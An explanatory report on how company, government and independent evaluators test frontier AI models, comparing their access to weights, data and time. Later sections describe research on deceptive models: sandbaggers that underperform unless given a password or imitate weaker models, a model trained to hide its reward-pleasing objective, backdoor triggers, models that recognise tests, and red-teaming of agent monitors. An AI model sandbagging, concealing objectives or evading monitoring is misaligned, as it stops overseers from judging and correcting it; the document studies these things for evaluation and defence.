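# Comparing AI Evaluators Who Have Different Access to the Same Model

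## Who evaluates frontier AI models, and why are their results hard to compare?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini. The companies that build these models, government institutes and independent organisations test them before and after release for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, such as whether a model can break into a computer network or would help someone make a pathogen. These tests are called evaluations. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, counted 1,120 distinct findings in 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

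Two of these groups often test the same model and get different numbers. One team may be better at testing, or the two may have worked under different access conditions. Access conditions cover everything an evaluator did or did not receive: a particular version of the model, a view of its inner workings, background information, time, computing budget, and terms about what it may say afterwards. A reader who sees only the two numbers cannot tell whether skill or access explains the difference.

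### The three groups of evaluators

Company evaluators are the developer's own testers, and the company uses their results to decide whether to keep training a model or to release it. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, says that if a model crosses a set capability threshold, the developer usually has to add safeguards, check that they work and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

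An AI company's own testers can talk directly to the engineers who trained the model. The company holds the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. It also knows what data the model was trained on and what earlier versions could do. According to a 2026 commentary in Fortune, most of the world's expertise in frontier AI safety is inside these companies. However, these testers are examining their employer's product. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues list expertise and low cost as the advantages of letting companies design the tests, and conflict of interest and weaker oversight as the disadvantages.

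The most prominent government evaluators are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has been building a testing team since November 2023, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. They tell governments what the models can do, especially where national security is at stake, and can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and attackers. Thurnherr and colleagues think that private organisations struggle to do large-scale work with such material, and in some areas cannot do it at all. They also warn against overstating the importance of classified access. Much of the testing for biological risk needs no security clearance because it measures ordinary skills, such as how well a model helps with laboratory methods and troubleshooting.

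When CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from across the US government may take part. A June 2026 executive order added a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for this assessment and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check.

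Independent evaluators are organisations that belong to neither AI companies nor governments. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of the software tasks a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research is known for its tests for deception. These organisations have no model of their own to promote, and like government institutes, they can run the same tests on models from rival companies. A company can test only those rival models that the public can use. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported pre-release testing by outside teams, and it lets them use their own methods.

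People dispute how independent these evaluators are. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that an evaluator who relies on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to please them. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports political attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophes from AI. Demand for outside scrutiny is growing nonetheless. An Illinois law will require larger frontier developers to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

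Outsiders can publish a finding, but companies do not have to act on it. Of 179 findings that met the Belfer Center researchers' criteria for significant risk, 154 had no publicly documented company response that was specific and proportionate. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, which a search of public documents would miss.

### One evaluation from task to judgement

One example is the test in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, of what was then Anthropic's newest model. UK AISI built the task, a simulated attack on a corporate network, and named it "The Last Ones". The attacker starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole system. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

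A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs a harness to attack anything. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code through which the model works on a task (UK AISI calls it a "scaffold"). It sends the model's commands to the simulated network and returns the results. Building a good harness is a large part of elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can give. The testers explicitly told the model to attack and let it use up to 100 million tokens in each attempt. A token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than the average English word.

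Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which was meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. However, it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack such equipment.

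Testers most easily claim too much in the last step, when they turn a score into a risk judgement. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) warns policymakers about companies that test a model on narrow tasks and then make much broader claims. UK AISI was careful here. It concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once someone had given it a way in. It declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended system, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It also expected scores to rise further with a budget above 100 million tokens.

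Another competent team could have made a different choice at every stage of this, and would probably have published a different number.

### Why one team reports 70% and another 40%

Suppose a company releases a model, and its own testers report that it solves 70% of a set of hacking tasks. Some weeks later, an outside team reports 40% on the same set, even though both teams are honest.

Luck might explain the gap between two evaluators' scores if the task set is small. Scores of 7 and 4 out of ten could easily differ by chance, but scores of 70 and 40 out of a hundred are very unlikely to. With a hundred tasks, the remaining possible explanations are skill, model access, information, time and budget, the version tested, scoring, and freedom to publish.

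The company's testers may be better at elicitation. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) lists several techniques: choosing prompt wording and settings, getting around the model's safeguards, building the harness, and fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on chosen data. The institute admitted that it was still far from eliciting everything a determined attacker could. But this work can also inflate a score if a team refines its harness on the same tasks it later reports, so UK AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for practice and testing. If the company's team skipped this precaution, the 40% may be closer to the truth.

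Another possibility is that the outside team tested a different version of the model. Outsiders commonly reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which sends their prompts to the company's servers and returns the answers without giving them access to the weights. The API may serve the public product, which refuses many requests to hack, while the company's testers can use a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. If the 40% counts refusals as failures, it does not separate tasks the model cannot do from tasks it refuses to do. One way to tell them apart is to read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for this purpose, though evaluators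 do not always get to see it.

Even a single team can have unequal access to the models it compares. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, against American models. They ran the closed American models without the safeguards that the companies apply to the public versions. They could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability was therefore based on one benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than the others.

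Evaluators also differ in what they know about a model, which is easier to overlook than their access to the model itself. A company's testers may know which tools the model used in training and which prompts worked in earlier internal tests, while an outside team has to rediscover this or do without. Charnock and colleagues expect such knowledge to help outsiders interpret their results and notice blind spots. But documents may not be enough. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026), Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

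Time and computing budget matter because a model with more tokens can try more things. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks in one of the institute's test sets. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. In its 2024 account, UK AISI allowed testers a few days for a light round of automated tests and several weeks for a full examination by human experts. An outside team with a week before release has to settle for something near the lighter end.

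The two teams may also have tested different models under one name. Developers save versions of a model, called checkpoints, throughout its development. After its first report on Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a newer checkpoint that completed "The Last Ones" in six out of ten attempts, while the older one had completed it in three. That gap alone is weak evidence because there were so few attempts, but the newer checkpoint also solved "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three out of ten attempts.

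Differences in scoring alone could produce a gap as wide as the one in the invented case. A team that counts completed attacks would score Mythos Preview's first ten attempts at "The Last Ones" at 30%, while a team that counts completed steps would score them at 69%. A third team might report only "solved", since the model completed the attack at least once. Scores also depend on how teams treat cheating, which means reaching the required result by a route the task was meant to exclude. UK AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability, according to the July 2026 entry in its *Updates on AISI's work*. A team that reads the records and excludes those successes will report a lower figure than one that relies on automated scoring.

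Finally, a result is published only if no one with the power to withhold it does so. The company might have run the tasks several times and published only the best result. The outside team might have a later result of 65% that its contract forbids it to release. UK AISI, a government body, says it cannot publish everything because its results often contain sensitive material. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports altogether.

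Another possible explanation is that the model reacts to who is testing it. Transluce, a non-profit lab, reported in August 2026 that frontier models behave somewhat differently depending on who they believe is asking, and tend to answer more cautiously when they think the user works at an AI lab. Krywko describes the effects as small on average, so they seem unlikely to account for a gap of 30 points.

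Several of these causes probably act together, and they affect one another. Permission to fine-tune a model is little use to a team with three days to use it. A tester who can ask the model's engineers for advice will look more skilled than an equally good tester who cannot.

### What would make the comparison fair?

That depends on what the comparison is for, and people who ask for a fair one may want either of two things.

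They may want to rank the teams, for instance because a government is choosing which one to hire. For that, both teams have to work on the same checkpoint with the same access, information, time and budget, and someone has to score their results by the same rules. Any remaining difference, chance aside, then reflects skill. The invented case does not meet these conditions. If the outsiders got their 40% in five days through the public API, and the company's testers needed three months and a helpful-only model to reach 70%, the outsiders might well be the better team.

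Or they may want to know what to believe about the model, because someone has to decide whether it is safe to release. Equal conditions are unnecessary for this and can even get in the way. A success that survives checking shows that the model can do the task, whoever obtained it and whatever advantages they had, while a failure shows only that one team did not get the model to do the task under the conditions it had. So if the company's scoring holds up, 70% is roughly the least the model can do, and the outsiders' 40% does not lower that estimate. The 40% may still be more useful for a narrower question, such as how much help an ordinary customer could get from the product with its safeguards on. Readers deciding what to believe about the model need a precise account from each team of what it tested and how.

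Comparing models and measuring the most they can do can require different test designs. UK AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per task keeps results comparable across models, but the institute acknowledges that the cap understates what the newest models can do.

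## What access do company, government and independent evaluators get?

Outside evaluators can usually prompt a model before its release and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought, but they often have only days to do it. The company's own testers can also look inside the model, retrain it and talk to the people who built it. The gap has narrowed unevenly since 2025. UK AISI and CAISI have studied how some companies' safeguards work, and in October 2026 a team from METR began receiving what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access".

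### Model access, information and time

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common way to describe differences in evaluators' access, which companies and evaluators had lacked. Their proposal separates what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have.

An evaluator who gets no access before release has to test the commercial product with its refusals in place. The product's query limits may also allow too few attempts for a reliable result. By then, customers already have access to any dangerous ability the evaluator finds.

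Evaluators with black-box access can only send prompts and read outputs, but before release the company can make this access more useful. It can provide several versions of the model, including earlier checkpoints and a helpful-only model. It can also reveal the raw chain of thought and let evaluators switch off its classifiers, which are separate filters that screen prompts and answers. Evaluators still have to infer everything from samples, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the prompts that users might send.

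Grey-box access lets evaluators see part of the model's internal workings. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every possible next token a score, or logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Suppose a model picks a dangerous answer to a multiple-choice question one time in a hundred. A black-box tester who asks the question 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer. An evaluator who can see the probabilities needs to ask only once. Long answers are harder to check this way, because the same dangerous advice can be worded in many ways. Grey-box evaluators may also fine-tune the model on their own data, change how it picks tokens, and see how the classifiers responded to each prompt. They may also see some activations, which are the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it processes an input.

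With white-box access, evaluators can see and change all the activations while the model runs. They also get gradients, which show how the output would shift if a given weight changed slightly, and they can test the classifiers separately from the model. When they fine-tune, they can write their own loss function, the formula for what training penalises. The company can provide this access without handing over a copy of the weights, by running the operations on its own servers.

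A company can share four kinds of information: its training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, its own test results, and its safeguards. Even a small item can change how an evaluator interprets a result. For example, companies usually give a product a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that precede every conversation. An evaluator who has read it can better judge whether the model failed to answer because of an instruction or because it did not know. Sometimes a company offers little more than a yes or no, as when OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A company that wanted to share a great deal could provide full test reports and transcripts, and let evaluators run controlled searches of the training data.

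Charnock and colleagues count anything up to about three weeks as a short evaluation. In that time a team can run existing tests and try basic attacks, but it usually cannot design new tests, build a harness for this particular model or repeat runs that failed. Longer evaluations cause delay, and the company may keep changing the model in the meantime, leaving evaluators with results for a version nobody will use. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles the final one, but how similar the two must be is still an open question.

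Calendar time is only a rough measure of effort. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing, so that a longer period means more expert hours. But ten people working for a week put in more total days than two people working for a month.

### Can more of one kind of access make up for less of another?

Training data and documentation only partly make up for a lack of white-box access. For example, a backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. A black-box tester has to find the trigger by chance. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors would remain very hard to detect this way even if the tester had the entire training dataset and the document that sets out the model's intended behaviour. White-box access makes the search easier because the evaluator can look for traces of the behaviour inside the model.

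Even evaluators with white-box access need to be told the company's plans for the model. They could study every activation and still not know which tools the company will connect to the model or how strictly it will set its filters.

Giving evaluators more information also helps little unless they have more time to read it, because a team with only a week may never open most of the documents it receives.

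More of one kind of access can sometimes make up for less of another. A team with little time can partly compensate if it sees token probabilities, because it then needs fewer samples for a precise estimate. A company that is nervous about disclosing training data could offer deeper access to the model instead. But these trade-offs mostly help evaluators measure what they already planned to measure. They help less with finding problems that nobody thought to look for or that the available methods cannot reach.

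### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three aspects into three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model access** | Black-box queries, checkpoints, helpful-only model, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, classifier responses | All activations, gradients and logits; custom loss functions; direct access to classifiers |
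| **Training data** | Topics included and excluded, subjects covered in safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents, and how the company selected and filtered them |
| **Set-up for customers** | System prompt, tools and permissions | Tool configurations and settings | Design of the harness |
| **Company's own tests** | Statements about the results | Detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
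| **Safeguards** | List of safeguards, their design and performance | Nothing further | Filter thresholds, attack prompts used in safety training, rules on employees' access |
| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the results. They think leading companies could offer AL2 today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, whose weights the company keeps private.

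The levels are useful shorthand for a request ("we need AL2"), but they describe real cases less well because the taxonomy allows companies to offer different depths of access on each row. For example, no single level fits an evaluator who has read confidential reports and interviewed staff but has never seen a token probability. Readers therefore learn more from the rows than from the level.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar-looking scale, but its four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of AI, its information security and how it makes safety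 decisions. An AAL-4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived the auditors about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues rate current best practice as AAL-1. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies and consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons.

A team can rank high on one scale and low on the other. For example, a team with AL3 access might spend two months studying a model's activations but have only the company's word that customers will get the same model. Its findings about the model it tested may be excellent, but they provide assurance about the product only to the extent that the company's word can be trusted.

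### What each group has received

Company evaluators already use white-box methods. Anthropic's testers searched the activations of Claude Mythos Preview for signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it, and they suppressed internal patterns linked to that recognition to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with the auditing non-profit AVERI, argues that if a company's own testers relied on some form of access, outside evaluators should get an equivalent unless the company can show that they do not need it.

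Outside evaluators get far less access than a company's own evaluators, and most get less than METR or Apollo Research. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments use only public information and public products. Companies that grant more access usually negotiate each contract separately and rarely publish the terms, so the known cases are probably a skewed sample. METR's engagements are among the best documented, through its 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and the dated entries in its *Updates*.

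| Date | Evaluator | What companies provided | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | METR and Apollo Research | Reasoning traces from GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Claude Sonnet 4.5, for less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| 2025 | UK AISI and US CAISI | Several versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, with details of their design, known weaknesses and classifier scores | Charnock and colleagues |
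| October 2025 (published) | METR | Internal Anthropic documents, written answers and interviews with key employees | METR |
| February to March 2026 | METR | The most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with raw chains of thought | METR |
| March 2026 (published) | One METR staff member | Three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents | METR |
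| July 2026 | UK AISI and US CAISI | Closed American models without their public safeguards | UK AISI and CAISI |
| October 2026 | A team from METR | Employee-like access at Anthropic | Anthropic |
| October 2026 (published) | One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit | Three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misaligned behaviour | METR |

An evaluator's access can vary more between engagements than its reputation suggests. In 2025, UK AISI learned in detail about the weaknesses of companies' filters, but it had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, which falls short even of AL1.

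The most detailed information government institutes have received is about safeguards. This helps them because knowing how a filter works makes it easier to judge whether an attacker could get past it. METR's access has shifted from single models towards companies' internal systems. Scores on a set of tasks would not reveal a flaw in the monitoring of AI agents, however good the testers were.

The order in which governments test can also affect how much time each one gets. In autumn 2026 the US government asked to test new models before UK AISI does. If a company agrees without starting government testing earlier, UK AISI may have fewer days left before release.

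### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators often got access only to the final checkpoint, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises three objections to this. First, companies use their models internally long before release, when a misaligned model could already do serious damage, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use and what happens when someone spots worrying behaviour. Third, models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them.

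Apollo's main example is the 2026 Hugging Face incident, which involved OpenAI's AI agents and a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour arose well before the final checkpoint existed, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it.

Apollo Research has an interest in embedding, since it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. Its point about internal use still holds, because no test can prevent harm that has already happened. Its point about models recognising tests supports deeper model access more than embedding, since a company could give an off-site team access to activations through an interface. Testing earlier does not strictly require embedding either. UK AISI has described a schedule that would trigger tests when a model in training overtakes the best existing ones, and again after major updates or outside advances that let users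 get more out of it. But an outside evaluator that depends on the company to announce each trigger could miss one.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the strongest pledge. In an essay quoted at length in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic promised to give this access whether or not others followed. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, made a looser promise to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, which a company could keep with ordinary testing through an API.

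Two partnerships followed. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced one on 18 September, under which the consulting firm would test models and safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were undecided and that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

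On 15 October Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. The company gave six METR employees equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Syzov's *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026, in Ukrainian) reports that these tools roughly match those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. It cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in certain categories.

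METR published results within weeks of the announcement. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from 5 November, was part of a larger "high-access assessment" for which Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other non-public data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), also writing for METR, had less access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It came out on 20 October, five days after the announcement, but they had started it under an earlier agreement and worked from the internal report alone. Readers should check the terms of each review, because someone who knew only the evaluator's name and the date would probably have assumed that this one had the broader access.

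The pledges have produced fewer visible results elsewhere. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also expanding its work with outside evaluators. The three-week exercise in the table gave two outsiders a close look at one OpenAI system, but only for that period and for a single purpose. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

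Gyges rejects the idea that METR could check Anthropic the way a regulator checks a bank, partly because METR has too few staff and partly because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. Six people can follow only some of what happens in a large company, and bank supervisors do not need the bank's permission to stay. Even if both objections are right, the arrangement could still produce better evidence than a few days with an API. The objections matter more for what happens if the evidence is unwelcome. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said access has to come with expertise and tests that others can repeat.

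### What the rules require

In the US, access depends on voluntary agreements. The White House wants the industry to find ways to police itself. Curi reported that in September 2026 a White House official complained to Axios that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything". Some officials and executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models instead, but their rivalry makes that unlikely.

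The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues designed AL1, AL2 and AL3 to match these three standards, but they concede that the Code can be read in other ways and that meeting one of the first two standards may not be enough to comply.

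The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The outside testers of Sonnet 4.5 had at most five. This alone does not prove a breach, since the Code allows for exceptions and the company's own team may have had longer. Charnock and colleagues found no frontier company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

For monitoring after release, signatories must give outside evaluators the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their chains of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that pre-release testers should get the same access, because the security risks are likely to be similar. The inference is sensible, but a company could dispute it.

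The Code is also more specific about a company's own evaluators. Apollo Research points out that adequate access for in-house teams includes activations, gradients and logits where appropriate. Apollo would like official guidelines to define "state of the art" access for outsiders and to include white-box methods in it.

Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to conduct its own evaluations of a model and to request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has drafted detailed rules for using this power, which cover access to a model's weights and to the infrastructure it runs on. With the weights, the Commission's experts could run any white-box test they had the skill and hardware for. No outside evaluator in the table is known to have had access to a model's weights.

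### Why companies withhold access, and what could be done about it

Security is the more obvious reason. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and probes its classifiers collects methods for getting past them, which would be useful to an attacker. Someone who analyses enough token probabilities can learn details of a model's size and architecture. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues also mention that evaluators who work for several companies may carry one company's know-how to another, even without bad intent.

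Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it considers both incidents near misses. A mistake like the exposed endpoint could do more harm if the evaluator held more confidential material.

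A model can also harm outside systems while it is being tested. An evaluator that tests hacking skills usually runs the model on its own network, so the developer depends on the evaluator's precautions. After incidents involving Claude in 2026, Anthropic resumed external cybersecurity testing with new security requirements for outside evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*.

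Many of the proposed remedies are ordinary practice in other industries. A company can keep the weights on its own servers, issue accounts that expire, limit each person to the material they need, log what they open, and show the most sensitive documents only in a room on site. Confidentiality agreements and background checks cover some of the remaining risk. Under METR's internal rules, only the researchers on a given evaluation can see what the model writes, and all staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026).

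*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from the developer. If the questions leaked into training data, a high score would mean little. UK AISI has therefore sought guarantees that companies will not log its tests. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where two parties can work together without revealing their data to each other, could in principle protect both sides. But they still handle very large computations poorly and require everyone to be online at the same time.

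Some safety-relevant information is too commercially sensitive to publish. Apollo Research suggests that a third party could examine the details of a training run and report only its conclusion. The public would then have to trust the evaluator instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the evaluator has reason to be more candid.

The other reason is limited staff time. Somebody at the company has to negotiate the terms, set up the accounts, answer questions and supervise the work, often in the busy weeks before a release. The company may have few people who know how to do this safely, and they may already be occupied. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies appoint a single liaison for each evaluation and adopt shared standards, so that companies and evaluators spend less time negotiating.

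They conclude that companies can probably manage both problems, and that AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks. One of their arguments is weak. They reason that because companies often volunteer for outside assessments, the benefits of wider access might outweigh the drawbacks. But companies have mostly volunteered for shallow access, and we can infer little from that about the drawbacks of deeper access. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is better evidence, although it involves six people from one organisation, and a company might find twenty evaluators from five organisations much harder to manage.

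The security argument is strongest for white-box methods and detailed documents about safeguards. It hardly explains a one-week limit on black-box testing, since two more weeks with the same API would reveal little more than the first. Staff time and release dates are more likely explanations, and a company could deal with both by starting the evaluation earlier.

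## How much does deeper access to a model change what evaluators find?

How much more evaluators find with deeper access depends on what they are looking for. The evidence that it helps is strongest for hidden abilities, because fine-tuning can recover knowledge that no tested prompt brought out. The evidence is mixed for hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty or a habit of flattering users. In several experiments, evaluators who prompted the model well did better than those who looked inside it.

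To measure the effect of access, researchers usually plant a behaviour in a model, give the model to people or AI agents who do not know what the behaviour is, and see who finds it. Tests of real frontier models cannot settle the question, because nobody knows what there was to find. Repeating the experiment enough times gives an estimate of detection power, the probability that an evaluator finds a property if the model has it. If two conditions differ only in access, the difference in their results is the access effect.

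### What each kind of access adds

Access to token probabilities mainly reduces sampling noise. If a model gives a certain answer with probability p, an evaluator who asks n times gets an estimate of p with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For an answer that comes up 1% of the time, 100 attempts leave a standard error of about one percentage point, as large as the quantity itself. Reducing that to a tenth of a point takes 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can see the probabilities doesn't need repeated sampling for short answers, but still has to think of the right question.

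Fine-tuning helps evaluators explain a low score. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, because it refuses, or because it deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). If a handful of training examples raises the score sharply, the model probably had most of the ability already, because so few examples can't teach it much.

Evaluators with access to a model's activations can build probes, which are simple classifiers that use the activations to estimate whether some property, such as dishonesty, is present. Evaluators train a probe on cases where they know the answer, for instance by instructing the model to be honest or dishonest, and then apply it to cases where they don't. A probe can detect information that never appears in the model's text, but it can also respond to something other than the property it is meant to detect.

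Training data can show where a behaviour came from. An evaluator who finds documents demonstrating a strange habit knows what to test for, and may be able to tell whether someone added them on purpose.

### The first blind auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to please reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. They also trained it not to admit this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its weights and training data, while the fourth could only query it through an API.

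The three teams with deep access found the objective, and the fourth team did not. These three teams searched the training data, tried prompting attacks and used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into components that people can often interpret. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model directly about its objective in this game had a 0% success rate under realistic conditions.

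This result seems to favor deep access, but it comes from only four teams. If one team was bound to fail for reasons unrelated to access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. Only that team worked without deep access, so its failure could reflect weaker skill, weaker access or bad luck. The successful teams also received both the weights and the training data, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Having each team work under every access condition would help, but a team cannot audit the same model again once it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) gives this as one reason to replace human auditors with AI agents, which can start afresh every time.

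### Access to the weights did not ensure detection

Taylor, Black and colleagues, most of whom worked at UK AISI, ran a harder game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. The password let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three models were benign, but the red team had given two of them odd behaviors, such as switching languages mid-reasoning, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

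In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and access to the models' weights and activations, but it could not train the models or use gradients. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It accused all three benign models of sandbagging and concluded that only "Cedar", which was a sandbagger, was fit for release.

Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model, down to the probabilities of individual tokens. Its mistakes were typical of a less able model, so the transcripts showed no sign of deception. The blue team's probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar on many of the tasks. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, another habit the red team had planted, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on them.

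In the second phase, the blue team got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune. It trained a model on a single correct solution to a task and checked whether the model's score on that task jumped. Cedar's scores rose so much that the team raised its estimate that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one of the benign models. However, it ran out of time to try the method on the hacking tasks where the other sandbagger, "Oak", underperformed, and wrongly lowered its suspicion of Oak from 93% to 49%. In the end, it classified two of the five models correctly, one fewer than if it had called every model benign.

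The same team worked in both phases, so differences in skill between teams cannot explain the change, as they might in the 2025 game. But in the second phase the team also had more time and could use what it had learned in the first. With one blue team and five models, an increase from one correct answer to two is almost no evidence of how much access matters. In a practice game against simpler models, the blue team had caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts and had accused no benign model. The red team's effort seems to have mattered at least as much as the blue team's access.

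The fine-tuning results are more useful. Training on a single solution brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, including Oak, whose hacking score rose by about 35 points when the researchers tried it after the game. It also raised the scores of some benign models, one of them by ten points on difficult science questions, so a jump does not prove that a model was hiding anything. Oak was sandbagging, but the password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so fine-tuning must have done more than undo that. This matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, since the higher score is the relevant one whether or not the model was hiding ability.

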